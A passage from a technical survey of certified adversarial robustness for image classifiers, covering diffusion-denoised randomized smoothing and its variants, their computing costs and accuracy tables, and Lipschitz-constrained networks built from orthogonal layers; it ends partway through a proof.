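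Sun and colleagues prove that the choice of noise level is safe if it stays the same for every image within the certified radius, a condition that needs its own certificate. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, try the noise levels in descending order and adjust the certificate for the levels they skip. A diffusion model is convenient for both methods because one model can clean images at any noise level.

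### Why one denoising step works better than many

A diffusion model generates a picture over hundreds of timesteps. At each one it estimates the clean image, then mixes this estimate with the current noisy image and some fresh noise to get a slightly less noisy image. Carlini and colleagues clean a smoothing copy by stopping after the first estimate. This is hundreds of times faster than running the full process, and classifiers recognise the result more often.

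The first estimate uses all the information the noisy copy contains about the original. Later steps cannot add to that information, and the fresh noise destroys some of it, so the model makes up any detail they add. In Carlini and colleagues' examples at σ = 1, a single step gave blurry pictures that were mostly faithful to the original, while the full process gave realistic pictures that sometimes showed something else.

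Many clean images could have produced a given noisy copy, some more likely than others. Zhang and colleagues prove that the output of a single denoising step approximates the average of these images, weighted by their probability. This average is blurry because it blends many images. The full denoising process instead draws one of these images at random.

Drawing a possible original at random hurts certification when the vote has to be nearly unanimous. Suppose 80% of the possible originals show one breed of dog and 20% show another. If the classifier recognises both breeds, random draws will give about a fifth of the votes to the wrong one, but certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 allows only about 2% of votes to differ. The blurred average of the possible originals may still look like the more probable breed every time.

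Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of random steps on ImageNet. When they classified one cleaned image per noisy copy, more steps lowered certified accuracy. They could reverse this by cleaning each copy many times and taking a vote among the results, but this took much more computation.

The problem seems to be the randomness rather than the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues also tried EDM, a deterministic sampler that refines the image over 18 steps without adding fresh noise. The table shows the percentage of cleaned images that each of two ordinary classifiers recognised.

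| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet (convolutional network) | one step | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide-ResNet | EDM | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | one step | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| ViT | EDM | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

EDM helped most where the noise was heavy and the classifier weak, with a gain of 18 points for the Wide-ResNet at σ = 1. It almost closed the gap between the two classifiers, which suggests that much of the transformer's advantage came from tolerating blurry images better. These figures are accuracies on denoised images, not certified accuracies. EDM runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy.

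Carlini and colleagues suspect that invented content also explains their weak results at radius 3, which requires the heaviest noise. Jeong and Shin describe how this can happen. As noise increases, each noisy copy contains less information about the class, so a good denoiser should produce varied images and the votes should scatter. Instead, the denoiser may rely on a cue such as the background and keep producing the same wrong class. The votes then agree on a wrong label, and the smoothed classifier can certify it.

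### Why training on many noise levels helps

A diffusion model used for a single step does the same job as the denoisers of Salman and colleagues, so the reason it should do better is not obvious. One difference is that Salman and colleagues trained each denoiser for one noise level, while a diffusion model trains on all levels at once. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by training seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. The table gives the percentage of denoised images that an ordinary ViT recognised for four kinds of training.

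| Noise in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level tested | 79.0 | 60.1 | 35.5 |
| The levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| All levels from 0 to 1 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| The full range of a diffusion model | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

A denoiser trained only on the noise level it was tested on did worse than one also trained on other levels. The difference between the top and bottom rows is 6.5 points at σ = 0.25 and about 12 at σ = 0.5. Specialised denoisers also did poorly at other levels. The one trained at σ = 0.25 led to only 16.2% accuracy on images with noise of σ = 0.5.

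The experiment measures this benefit but does not explain it. A plausible reason is that a denoiser has to learn what real pictures look like at every noise level, and it learns something different from each. Fine texture is still visible under light noise, but heavy noise hides everything except the overall layout.

### How much of the gain comes from the denoiser

Carlini and colleagues used a better denoiser than earlier ones, but their classifier was also much larger than the ResNet-50 of most earlier work and had trained on extra data, a bigger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. To separate the effects of these changes, Zhang and colleagues put the same diffusion model in front of an ordinary ResNet-50, and they also trained BEiT on noisy images and smoothed it without a denoiser. The table combines their figures with the earlier ones (certified accuracy in percent).

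| Classifier | How it copes with noise | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | custom denoiser | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | diffusion model | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| ResNet-50 | training on noisy images | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| BEiT | diffusion model | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| BEiT | training on noisy images | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |

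At radius 0.5, replacing the custom denoiser with a diffusion model raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy by 16 points. Replacing the ResNet-50 with BEiT, a stronger classifier, added another 22 points. Without BEiT, the method would have stayed below the 57% that specially trained networks had already reached.

For a given classifier, the diffusion model certified about as many images at radius 0.5 as training on noisy images did. At radius 3 it certified fewer, by 2.4 points for the ResNet-50 and 3.9 for BEiT. A diffusion model is therefore more a substitute for noise training than an improvement on it. Its practical advantage is that the same denoiser works with any classifier and noise level, so a better classifier can be certified as soon as someone releases it. The BEiT results are not exactly comparable, since Zhang and colleagues trained their BEiT on smaller images (224 by 224)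 and tested it on 500 photographs instead of 1,000.

Switching from ResNet-50 to BEiT still brings a larger network, a newer design and more training data at once. A test by Xiao and colleagues gives some idea of how much the data matters. Using Carlini and colleagues' method at σ = 0.25, a Wide-ResNet trained only on standard ImageNet had a certified accuracy of 67% at radius 0.25, compared with 76% for BEiT. The Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy was still 48% at radius 0.75, about the same as that of Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 at radius 0.5. So a good classifier can do fairly well without extra data.

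The CIFAR-10 results are similar. A Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 certified 55.7% of images at radius 0.5, and a ViT with extra training data certified 63.0%. When Carlini and colleagues briefly trained the Wide-ResNet on cleaned images, it certified 63.8% without the extra data. The extra data had mainly made the ViT less sensitive to the difference between cleaned images and real photographs. Later work, such as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), addresses this difference.

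### The computing cost of a certificate

Carlini and colleagues call their method "free" because it requires no training, but certification itself is expensive. They give the latency of the diffusion model and classifier together as 1.5 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, at a batch size of 32. This could mean 1.5 seconds for each noisy copy or 1.5 seconds for a batch of 32 copies, and the two readings lead to very different costs:

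| Meaning of "1.5 seconds" | Time per noisy copy | Time per certificate (10,000 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| For each copy | 1.5 seconds | 4.2 hours |
| For each batch of 32 copies | 0.047 seconds | 7.8 minutes |

Measurements by Zhang and colleagues support the running time of 7.8 minutes rather than 4.2 hours. On a different card, an RTX A6000, cleaning 10,000 copies of an ImageNet picture with the same diffusion model took 553 seconds and classifying the results with a ResNet-50 took 11 seconds, for a total of 9.4 minutes.

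Each certificate takes about eight minutes, so testing 1,000 images on one A100 takes around 130 hours at one noise level and about 390 at all three. The full ImageNet test set of 50,000 images would take nine months per noise level. Using 100,000 copies, as Cohen and colleagues did, would raise the time for a single image to 1.3 hours.

Almost all of this time goes into the denoiser. Zhang and colleagues found that it took 50 times as long as the ResNet-50, so a noise-trained ResNet-50 with no denoiser could certify about 50 images in the time the combined system takes to certify one. A method that runs the diffusion model more often takes proportionally longer. If a deterministic sampler needed 35 runs per copy on ImageNet, as EDM did on CIFAR-10, one certificate would take about four and a half hours.

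Predicting a label without a radius is faster. With 100 noisy copies it takes roughly five seconds on an A100, whereas Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 took 0.15 seconds on an older card. Five seconds may be acceptable for checking a few important pictures, but not for a live video feed.

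## Adapting the classifier and the denoiser

Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model and a classifier released by other researchers, without modifying either. Later methods raise certified accuracy by using more computation on each noisy copy or by training one of the two networks further. On ImageNet, the main ones all keep the same 2021 diffusion model.

### Denoising each copy many times

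A diffusion model that runs for several steps produces sharp images, but they vary randomly, which splits the classifier's vote. *DensePure*, by Xiao and colleagues, addresses this by holding a separate vote for each noisy copy. It denoises the copy 40 times with different random seeds, using ten steps each time. The classifier labels all 40 results, and the most frequent label becomes that copy's single vote in the overall count.

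If a single random draw gives the wrong label a fifth of the time, a majority vote over 40 draws is wrong about once in 50,000 votes. The smoothing theorem still applies because the inner vote is part of the base classifier. The base classifier is now random, but the theorem requires only the probability of each label.

Xiao and colleagues tested on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the same BEiT classifier as Carlini and colleagues. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with results from Xiao and colleagues' re-run of the single-step method in brackets.

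| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 84.0 (82.0) | 77.8 (74.0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 80.2 (77.2) | 75.6 (71.8) | 67.0 (59.8) | 54.6 (47.0) | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1 | 67.8 (64.6) | 61.4 (57.8) | 55.6 (49.2) | 50.0 (40.6) | 42.2 (31.0) | 25.8 (19.0) |

The gain is 3.8 points at radius 0.5 and 11.2 points at radius 2. Heavy noise makes the original image more uncertain, so there is more disagreement for the inner vote to resolve. The inner vote also helps a weaker classifier more. With a Wide-ResNet trained only on standard ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 rose from 48% to 61%.

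The method runs the diffusion model 400 times for every noisy copy instead of once. At the speed Carlini and colleagues reported, a certificate based on 10,000 copies would take about 52 hours on one A100 graphics card, compared with eight minutes for the single-step method. Xiao and colleagues call this the main limitation of the 400-run method and suggest a lighter setting with ten cleanings of two steps each, which would still take over two and a half hours per image.

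### Letting the denoiser look at the image again

In ordinary smoothing, the denoiser sees one noisy copy and has to make do with it. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, let it consult the input several times, with enough noise each time to keep the proof valid. Their procedure produces one vote as follows:

1. Start from pure noise, which contains no information about the input.
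2. At each of 20 timesteps, let the diffusion model predict a clean image. Blend this prediction with the actual input, giving the input a weight of 80% or 90%, and add fresh noise.
3. Keep a running total of how much these looks at the input could reveal. When the total reaches a fixed budget, stop using the input.
4. Finish the denoising without it and classify the result.

The accounting comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy output can reveal about the data behind it. If several looks have noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on, together they reveal as much as a single look with noise level σ, where

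1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

An attacker can influence the result only through the noisy observations made at each step. The noise at each step can depend on the image produced so far, as long as the total stays within the budget. The budget fixes the overall σ, and the usual formula then gives the certified radius.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues compared this method with single-step denoising and *DensePure* on 250 ImageNet photographs, using the same BEiT classifier for all three methods. The table shows the percentage of photographs classified correctly with a certified radius above zero.

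| Method | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step denoising | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| *DensePure*, one cleaning per copy | 57.6 | 40.0 | 25.6 |
| *DensePure*, vote over five cleanings | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Adaptive, many steps after the budget runs out | 58.8 | 40.8 | 27.6 |
| The same, vote over five cleanings | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |
| Adaptive, one step after the budget runs out | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |

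The last row differs from the fourth only in how the denoising ends. Steps taken after the budget is used up add fresh noise but no information about the input, and they lower the method's results by 2.4 to 4 points. At σ = 1, the single-step method is still the best of the six. The adaptive method helps only under heavier noise, where a single step gives a very blurred picture. It beats single-step denoising by 6.4 points at σ = 1.5, but the lead narrows at larger radii.

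At σ = 1.5, voting over five cleanings raised *DensePure*'s figure in the table from 40.0% to 45.6%, but it lowered the share of photographs for which the correct class led the vote, with or without a certificate, from 58.0% to 55.2%. A majority vote strengthens whichever label is ahead, which produces more certificates for easy images but can turn a narrow lead for the wrong class into a clear one on hard images.

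### Adding noise back after denoising

*DiffSmooth* (Zhang et al.) repeats only the classification, because denoising takes almost all of the computing time. It denoises each noisy copy once, makes several versions of the result by adding fresh, weaker noise, and averages the classifier's confidence in each class over them. The class with the highest average gets the copy's vote. Each extra classification by a ResNet-50 adds only about 2% to the running time.

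This classifier was trained on noisy images, so cleaned images are unfamiliar to it. Adding noise back makes them resemble its training data again. The best strength for the added noise was close to the training noise level for a classifier trained with plain Gaussian noise, and about half that level for one also trained on adversarial examples.

In CIFAR-10 tests of a ResNet-110, a small convolutional network, combining noise training with diffusion denoising certified more images at radius 0.5 than either method alone. A noise-trained network certified 42.8% of images by itself, and an ordinary network behind a diffusion model certified 45.8%. The noise-trained network certified 59.2% with both denoising and added noise.

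On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report that certified accuracy at radius 1.5 improves from 36.0% to 53.0%. They also report 48.2% at radius 1, which must be for a different set of classifiers, because any image certified at 1.5 is also certified at 1. The 53.0% is probably for BEiT and the 48.2% for a ResNet-50. If so, the 53.0% should be compared with the 38% that BEiT certifies at radius 1.5 with either noise training alone or a diffusion model alone, and the gain is about 15 points instead of 17.

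Shpilevskiy and colleagues consider *DiffSmooth* risky because it relies on stronger assumptions than other smoothing methods. This is a fair criticism of its theory. Zhang and colleagues prove that a denoised image probably lies within a certain distance of the original, but for an image of d values that distance is at least σ√d, about the size of the noise itself, so the bound guarantees very little. However, the certificate does not depend on this bound, because it comes from counting the votes of the complete base classifier, including the denoiser and the added noise.

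### Combining several noise levels

Jeong and Shin combine noise levels of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in one system. The system starts with the heaviest noise and accepts the result if one class has more than half of the vote. Otherwise it moves to the next level down.

The certificate has to rule out two kinds of failure. A perturbation could overturn the vote at the level that gave the answer, or it could push another class above one half at a level that the system had skipped. The certified radius is therefore the smallest of

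σₖΦ⁻¹(pₖ) and σⱼΦ⁻¹(1 − qⱼ) for every skipped level j

where pₖ is the winner's share of the vote at the level used, and qⱼ is the largest share of any other class at skipped level j. Suppose that no class wins at σ = 1, but a wrong class gets 40% of the vote. A perturbation of size 0.25 might be enough to bring it to 50%. The certified radius then cannot exceed 0.25, even if the vote at σ = 0.25 would by itself certify 0.7.

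Jeong and Shin used a vision transformer derived from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet, where it labels 85.2% of clean photographs correctly. Certified accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| System | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 only | 78.8 | 61.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 only | 65.8 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 23.6 | 0 |
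| σ = 1 only | 30.6 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
| All three levels | 69.0 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 14.6 |
| All three levels, fine-tuned denoiser | 72.5 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 19.9 | 14.1 |

The combined system is much better than σ = 1 alone and can still certify a radius of 2. But at radius 0.5 its certified accuracy is 17 points lower than that of σ = 0.25 alone, even with the fine-tuned denoiser, and at radius 1 it is 11 points lower than that of σ = 0.5 alone. A single noise level is therefore still the better choice when the relevant radius is known. Otherwise, combining only the two lower levels is a good compromise. With the fine-tuned denoiser, that system has a clean accuracy of 76.6% and a certified accuracy of 54.6% at radius 0.5 and 39.8% at radius 1.

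The system's weak point is that once a class wins at a high noise level, even a wrong one, it never uses the more accurate lower levels. On CIFAR-10, combining the levels greatly reduced the number of images without a clear winner but raised confident errors from 7.6% to 14.5%.

Jeong and Shin fine-tuned the denoiser to reduce such errors. They added two terms to its usual training loss:

- The Brier loss is the squared difference between the classifier's probabilities for the denoised image and the correct answer. It applies unless the classifier is confidently wrong.
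- The anti-consistency loss applies when two noisy copies of an image produce the same wrong class. It pushes one of the two predictions away from that class, so that the vote splits and the system moves on to a lower noise level.

Adapting the denoiser took about four days on eight V100 GPUs. On ImageNet, it raised the three-level system's clean accuracy by 3.5 points, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by only 1.6 points. Its advantage over fine-tuning the classifier is that one denoiser works at every noise level, whereas the best classifier may be different for each.

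### How denoising errors change what the classifier sees

Fine-tuning the classifier is the more common choice. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, by Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025), explains that fine-tuning helps because the classifier was trained on real photographs but receives only the denoiser's output in denoised smoothing. This difference between training inputs and later inputs is a covariate shift.

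The size of the shift follows from the denoising formula. The diffusion model estimates the noise ε in a copy as ε̂, and subtracts the estimate. If the estimate were perfect, this would return the original image x. What it actually returns is

denoised image = x + σ × (ε − ε̂)

The error in the noise estimate therefore stays in the image, multiplied by the noise level σ. If σ doubles and the estimation error stays the same, the denoised image is twice as far from the original. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that this distance grew steadily with σ, as did LPIPS, which uses a neural network's internal features to estimate how different two pictures look to people.

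Even the best possible estimate of the image is blurred, so a better-trained diffusion model cannot remove the error completely. But the classifier can learn to recognise blurred images.

The simplest way to adapt the classifier is to add random noise to the training images, denoise them in one step, and continue training the classifier on the results with their correct labels. Carlini and colleagues had already done this on CIFAR-10. Hedayatnia and colleagues object that random noise mostly produces typical errors, while a large certified radius requires the classifier to label almost every noisy copy correctly, including those the denoiser handles badly.

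### Training on the most misleading noise

Their solution is to search for noise that leads to a misleading denoised image and to train the classifier on that image. On ImageNet, each training example goes through the following steps:

1. Draw random Gaussian noise, add it to the photograph, and denoise the result in one step.
2. Classify the denoised image and calculate how the classifier's loss would change with each noise value.
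3. Shift every noise value by 0.05 standard deviations in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Add the altered noise to the original photograph, denoise it again, and train the classifier to give this image the correct label.

The second step must compute gradients through both the diffusion model and the classifier, so training is slower than with random noise. Certification takes as long as before, because the new classifier replaces the old one.

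The search can also make several smaller decisions by repeating the second and third steps before the classifier trains on the result. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, more repetitions generally helped at large radii and hurt at small ones. Hedayatnia and colleagues used only one repetition on ImageNet to save time.

They tested three versions of BEiT-v2, a classifier with 87 million parameters, on 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

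| Noise level | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | not adapted | 73 | 62 | 54 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | random noise | 76 | 68 | 59 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | adversarial noise | 79 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1 | not adapted | 59 | 54 | 47 | 37 | 30 | 23 | 13 |
| σ = 1 | random noise | 67 | 62 | 53 | 47 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
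| σ = 1 | adversarial noise | 68 | 60 | 57 | 49 | 40 | 38 | 29 |

With the better noise level for each radius, adversarial noise gives certified accuracies of 74%, 64%, 40% and 29% at radii 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, compared with 68%, 59%, 39% and 22% for random noise. The test used only 100 images, so the one-point lead at radius 2 is not meaningful and the other leads are uncertain. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, adversarial noise also raised certified accuracy, from 57.0% to 62.8% at radius 0.5 and from 42.8% to 46.6% at radius 1.

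The explanation for the gain is less certain than the gain itself. Adding a change Δ to the noise has exactly the same effect as adding σΔ to the photograph:

x + σ(ε + Δ) = (x + σΔ) + σε

The method is therefore a form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attacker has altered. At σ = 0.5, the shift of 0.05 standard deviations changes each pixel value by about six grey levels. Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in 2019 that adversarial training raises the certified accuracy of smoothed classifiers that have no denoiser. On ImageNet, adversarially trained classifiers reached 54% at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for those trained on noise alone. The method's improvement may come as much from this effect as from tolerance of denoising errors, and the experiments don't separate the two.

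Hedayatnia and colleagues also report the average certified radius, which rose from 1.311 to 1.367 at σ = 0.5 and from 2.113 to 2.212 at σ = 1. Their formula assigns misclassified images a radius of zero, but the reported values fit the certified accuracies in the table only if the average excludes those images. Including them gives about 1.08 instead of 1.367, and 1.50 instead of 2.212. This affects comparisons with other papers, such as Jeong and Shin's, whose averages include the zeros.

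The claim of the best results at every radius holds only in comparison with the versions of Carlini and colleagues' method in the table. *DensePure* had certified 77.8% at radius 0.5, 67.0% at radius 1 and 42.2% at radius 2. However, the differences are within the uncertainty of a 100-image test. The fine-tuned classifier is also less than a third the size of *DensePure*'s and needs one diffusion run per noisy copy instead of 400.

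### Which changes produced the gains

Papers use different classifiers and test images, so the safest comparisons are within a single experiment that changed one thing. The table lists the change in certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percentage points. The first two rows combine figures for the original method and its predecessors, and the others come from experiments by Hedayatnia and colleagues, Jeong and Shin, and Xiao and colleagues.

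| Change | Tested with | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom denoiser replaced by diffusion model | ResNet-50 | +16 | +19 | +16 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 replaced by BEiT | diffusion model | +22 | +21 | +16 | +12 | +5 |
| Classifier fine-tuned with random noise | BEiT-v2 | +6 | +5 | +9 | +9 | +9 |
| Adversarial noise instead of random noise | BEiT-v2 | +6 | +5 | +7 | +1 | +7 |
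| Denoiser fine-tuned | CLIP, three noise levels | +2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | – |
| 40 cleanings per copy with a vote | BEiT | +4 | +7 | +8 | +11 | +7 |

Better pretrained networks account for most of the progress at radius 0.5. At radius 3, a stronger classifier added only 5 points, while the two kinds of fine-tuning together added 16. This is probably because certifying a large radius requires heavy noise, which makes denoised images look least like the classifier's training photographs.

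A classifier's accuracy on clean photographs is a poor predictor of its accuracy on denoised ones. The CLIP and BEiT-v2 classifiers are both base-size models, but at σ = 1, without adaptation, CLIP had a clean accuracy of 30.6% and BEiT-v2 had 59%. This may be because BEiT models learn by filling in hidden parts of images, which could prepare them better for missing detail. These experiments all use the same diffusion model from 2021, so it is unknown how much a later diffusion model, or a flow model (a related kind of image generator), would improve the results.

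Combining methods may improve results by less than the sum of their separate gains. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Jeong and Shin certified 50.6% of images at radius 0.5 with no fine-tuning, 53.3% after fine-tuning the denoiser, 52.7% after fine-tuning the classifier, and 53.5% after fine-tuning both. Evidently, the two networks can correct many of the same errors. None of the ImageNet experiments combines a fine-tuned classifier with *DensePure*'s repeated cleaning.

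Changes to the certification method have contributed little so far. *DensePure*, *DiffSmooth* and the fine-tuned classifiers all use Cohen and colleagues' original formula, and their gains come from base classifiers that vote more consistently. Combining noise levels makes a single system more versatile but does not beat the best single level at small radii, and adaptive denoising helps only under very heavy noise. Lin and colleagues do report higher certified accuracy on ImageNet, for both ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, but the reliability of their certificates depends on how accurately they approximate the vote.

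## Building a network with a known bound on its sensitivity

Randomized smoothing works with any network and certifies the majority vote of its predictions on noisy copies of the image. The alternative is to build a network whose scores provably change by at most a known multiple of the change in the image. Running this network once on the image gives both the label and the certified radius, without noise or sampling.

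The limit on the rate of change is the Lipschitz constant. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, with both sides measured in the ℓ2 norm. A network with a constant of at most 1 is called 1-Lipschitz.

### From the margin to a radius

The network computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the difference between that score and the runner-up's. A perturbation δ changes the whole list of scores by a vector of length at most L‖δ‖. The change that hurts the winner most lowers its score by L‖δ‖/√2 and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2 × L × ‖δ‖, and the prediction cannot change while this is less than the margin:

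certified radius = margin / (√2 × L)

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives a picture the scores 1.3 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for frog. The margin is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.35. If the picture shows a cat, it counts towards certified accuracy at radius 36/255, which requires a margin of 0.2, but not at radius 0.5, which requires 0.71. With the same scores and L = 10, the radius would be 0.035.

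Brau and colleagues point out that the radius formula for smoothing has the same form, with the gap between the transformed vote shares in place of the margin and 2/σ in place of √2 × L.

### Why an ordinary network gets a useless radius

A large margin is weak evidence of robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 reduced it to zero, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 100. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, which was enough to certify a radius of 0.24.

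Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to find by multiplying the constants of its layers. The constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Ten such pairs give a bound of about a million, and a margin of 10 would then give a certified radius of 0.000007. Prach and Lampert (2022) explain in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* that in real networks, too, the direction one layer stretches most is usually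 not the one the next layer stretches most.

The network has to be trained under the constraint on its sensitivity, because dividing the weights by a constant after training shrinks the margin along with the bound and so does not help.

Orthogonal matrices avoid the overestimate. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, which means that ‖Qv‖ = ‖v‖ for every vector v. The product bound for a stack of such layers is therefore 1, which is also the stack's true Lipschitz constant. Layers that never stretch but sometimes shrink also have a product of at most 1, but their true constant may be much lower, which wastes part of the allowed sensitivity. They can also weaken the gradients used in training. If each of 30 layers shrank the gradient by 10%, only about 4% of it would reach the first layer.

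### Imposing the bound during training

The oldest approach adds a penalty to the training loss. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalise the squared entries of WᵀW − I, a matrix that is zero when W is orthogonal. Training must also reduce the classification loss, so the weights end up close to orthogonal, but this is not guaranteed.

Most later methods reparameterize the layer. The optimizer adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where the formula Φ returns a permitted matrix for every θ, so ordinary optimizers work without modification. Every training step has to compute Φ and its gradient, but for most methods W can be stored once training ends.

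The third approach changes the optimizer so that the weights never leave the set of orthogonal matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, update an orthogonal matrix X as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient and remove the part that would break orthogonality.
2. Turn the rest into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ, meaning that Δᵀ = −Δ.
3. Replace X with X × exp(Δ). The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the product is too.
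4. Once per pass through the training data, replace X with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove accumulated errors.

Training steps in large networks are small, so a few terms of the exponential series, such as I + Δ + Δ²/2, are usually accurate enough. The procedure adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

This update works for matrices but not for convolutions, the usual layers for images, which apply the same small grid of weights (the kernel) at every position. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent update for kernels. *LipNeXt* therefore combines orthogonal matrices, which mix the channels at each position, with shifts that move some channels by one pixel. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that, if the image wraps around at the edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution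 is a shift, possibly with a change of sign, so restricting single-channel convolutions to shifts loses little.

### Orthogonal layers

Convolutions are also the main difficulty for reparameterized layers. Making the kernel orthogonal as a matrix does not by itself make the convolution orthogonal, because the regions the kernel covers at neighbouring positions overlap. The constructions below differ mostly in how they handle this overlap. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, provides many such layers through one interface.

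**The Cayley transform.** This turns any square matrix B into an orthogonal one:

A = B − Bᵀ, Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

A is skew-symmetric, so Av is perpendicular to v for every vector v. The vectors (I + A)v and (I − A)v therefore have the same length, and Q maps the first to the second. For two-by-two matrices, the result is a rotation by 2 arctan(a), where a is the size of A's off-diagonal entries. This angle can approach a half-turn but never reach it. For matrices of any size, the transform cannot produce one that exactly reverses any direction.

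*Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) applies the Cayley transform to convolutions through the Fourier transform, which splits a convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. If each of these matrices preserves length, so does the convolution. For an s × s image with c channels, this means inverting s² matrices of size c × c, which takes time proportional to s²c³. Increasing the image size from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 multiplies the number of matrices by 49.

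The method also requires the image to wrap around at its edges. It cannot reduce the resolution by skipping positions, so Trockman and Kolter rearrange pixels into extra channels instead. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes a version of the transform for rectangular matrices, which is used for layers that change the number of channels.

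**Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC).** Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, use the matrix exponential instead. They flip a kernel M in both directions, swap its input and output channels, and subtract the result from M. The new kernel L acts as a skew-symmetric matrix. The layer then computes

x + L⋆x + (L⋆L⋆x)/2! + (L⋆L⋆L⋆x)/3! + …

where ⋆ denotes convolution. Cutting the series off after k terms causes an error of at most ‖J‖ᵏ/k!, where J is the matrix that L represents. With a norm of 1.8 and 12 terms, this is about 0.0000024. The image no longer has to wrap around, but the layer needs a convolution for almost every term, and in the standard implementation it repeats them for each new image.

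*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) treats a layer as a step in time and shows that the Cayley transform and SOC both follow the rotation dx/dt = Ax. The exponential used in SOC is the exact solution, and the Cayley transform is a numerical approximation that also preserves length exactly.

**Block reflectors.** Lai and colleagues (2025) use a formula that Brau and colleagues give as

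W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ

The product θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by θ's columns. W subtracts twice this projection from the vector, which reverses that part and leaves the rest unchanged, as a mirror does. The matrix θ needs fewer columns than rows, since otherwise W would reverse the whole vector. If θ has m columns, the matrix to invert is only m × m. Convolutional layers again apply this construction after a Fourier transform, one frequency at a time. The Cayley transform cannot produce such a reflection, and two reflections in a row can produce a rotation.

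### Layers that may shrink but never stretch

Prach and Lampert avoid both inversions and series. Their almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer (AOL) takes an unrestricted matrix P and rescales its columns:

W = PD, where D is diagonal and Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2)

The proof is short. For a vector v of length 1, let w = Dv. Then

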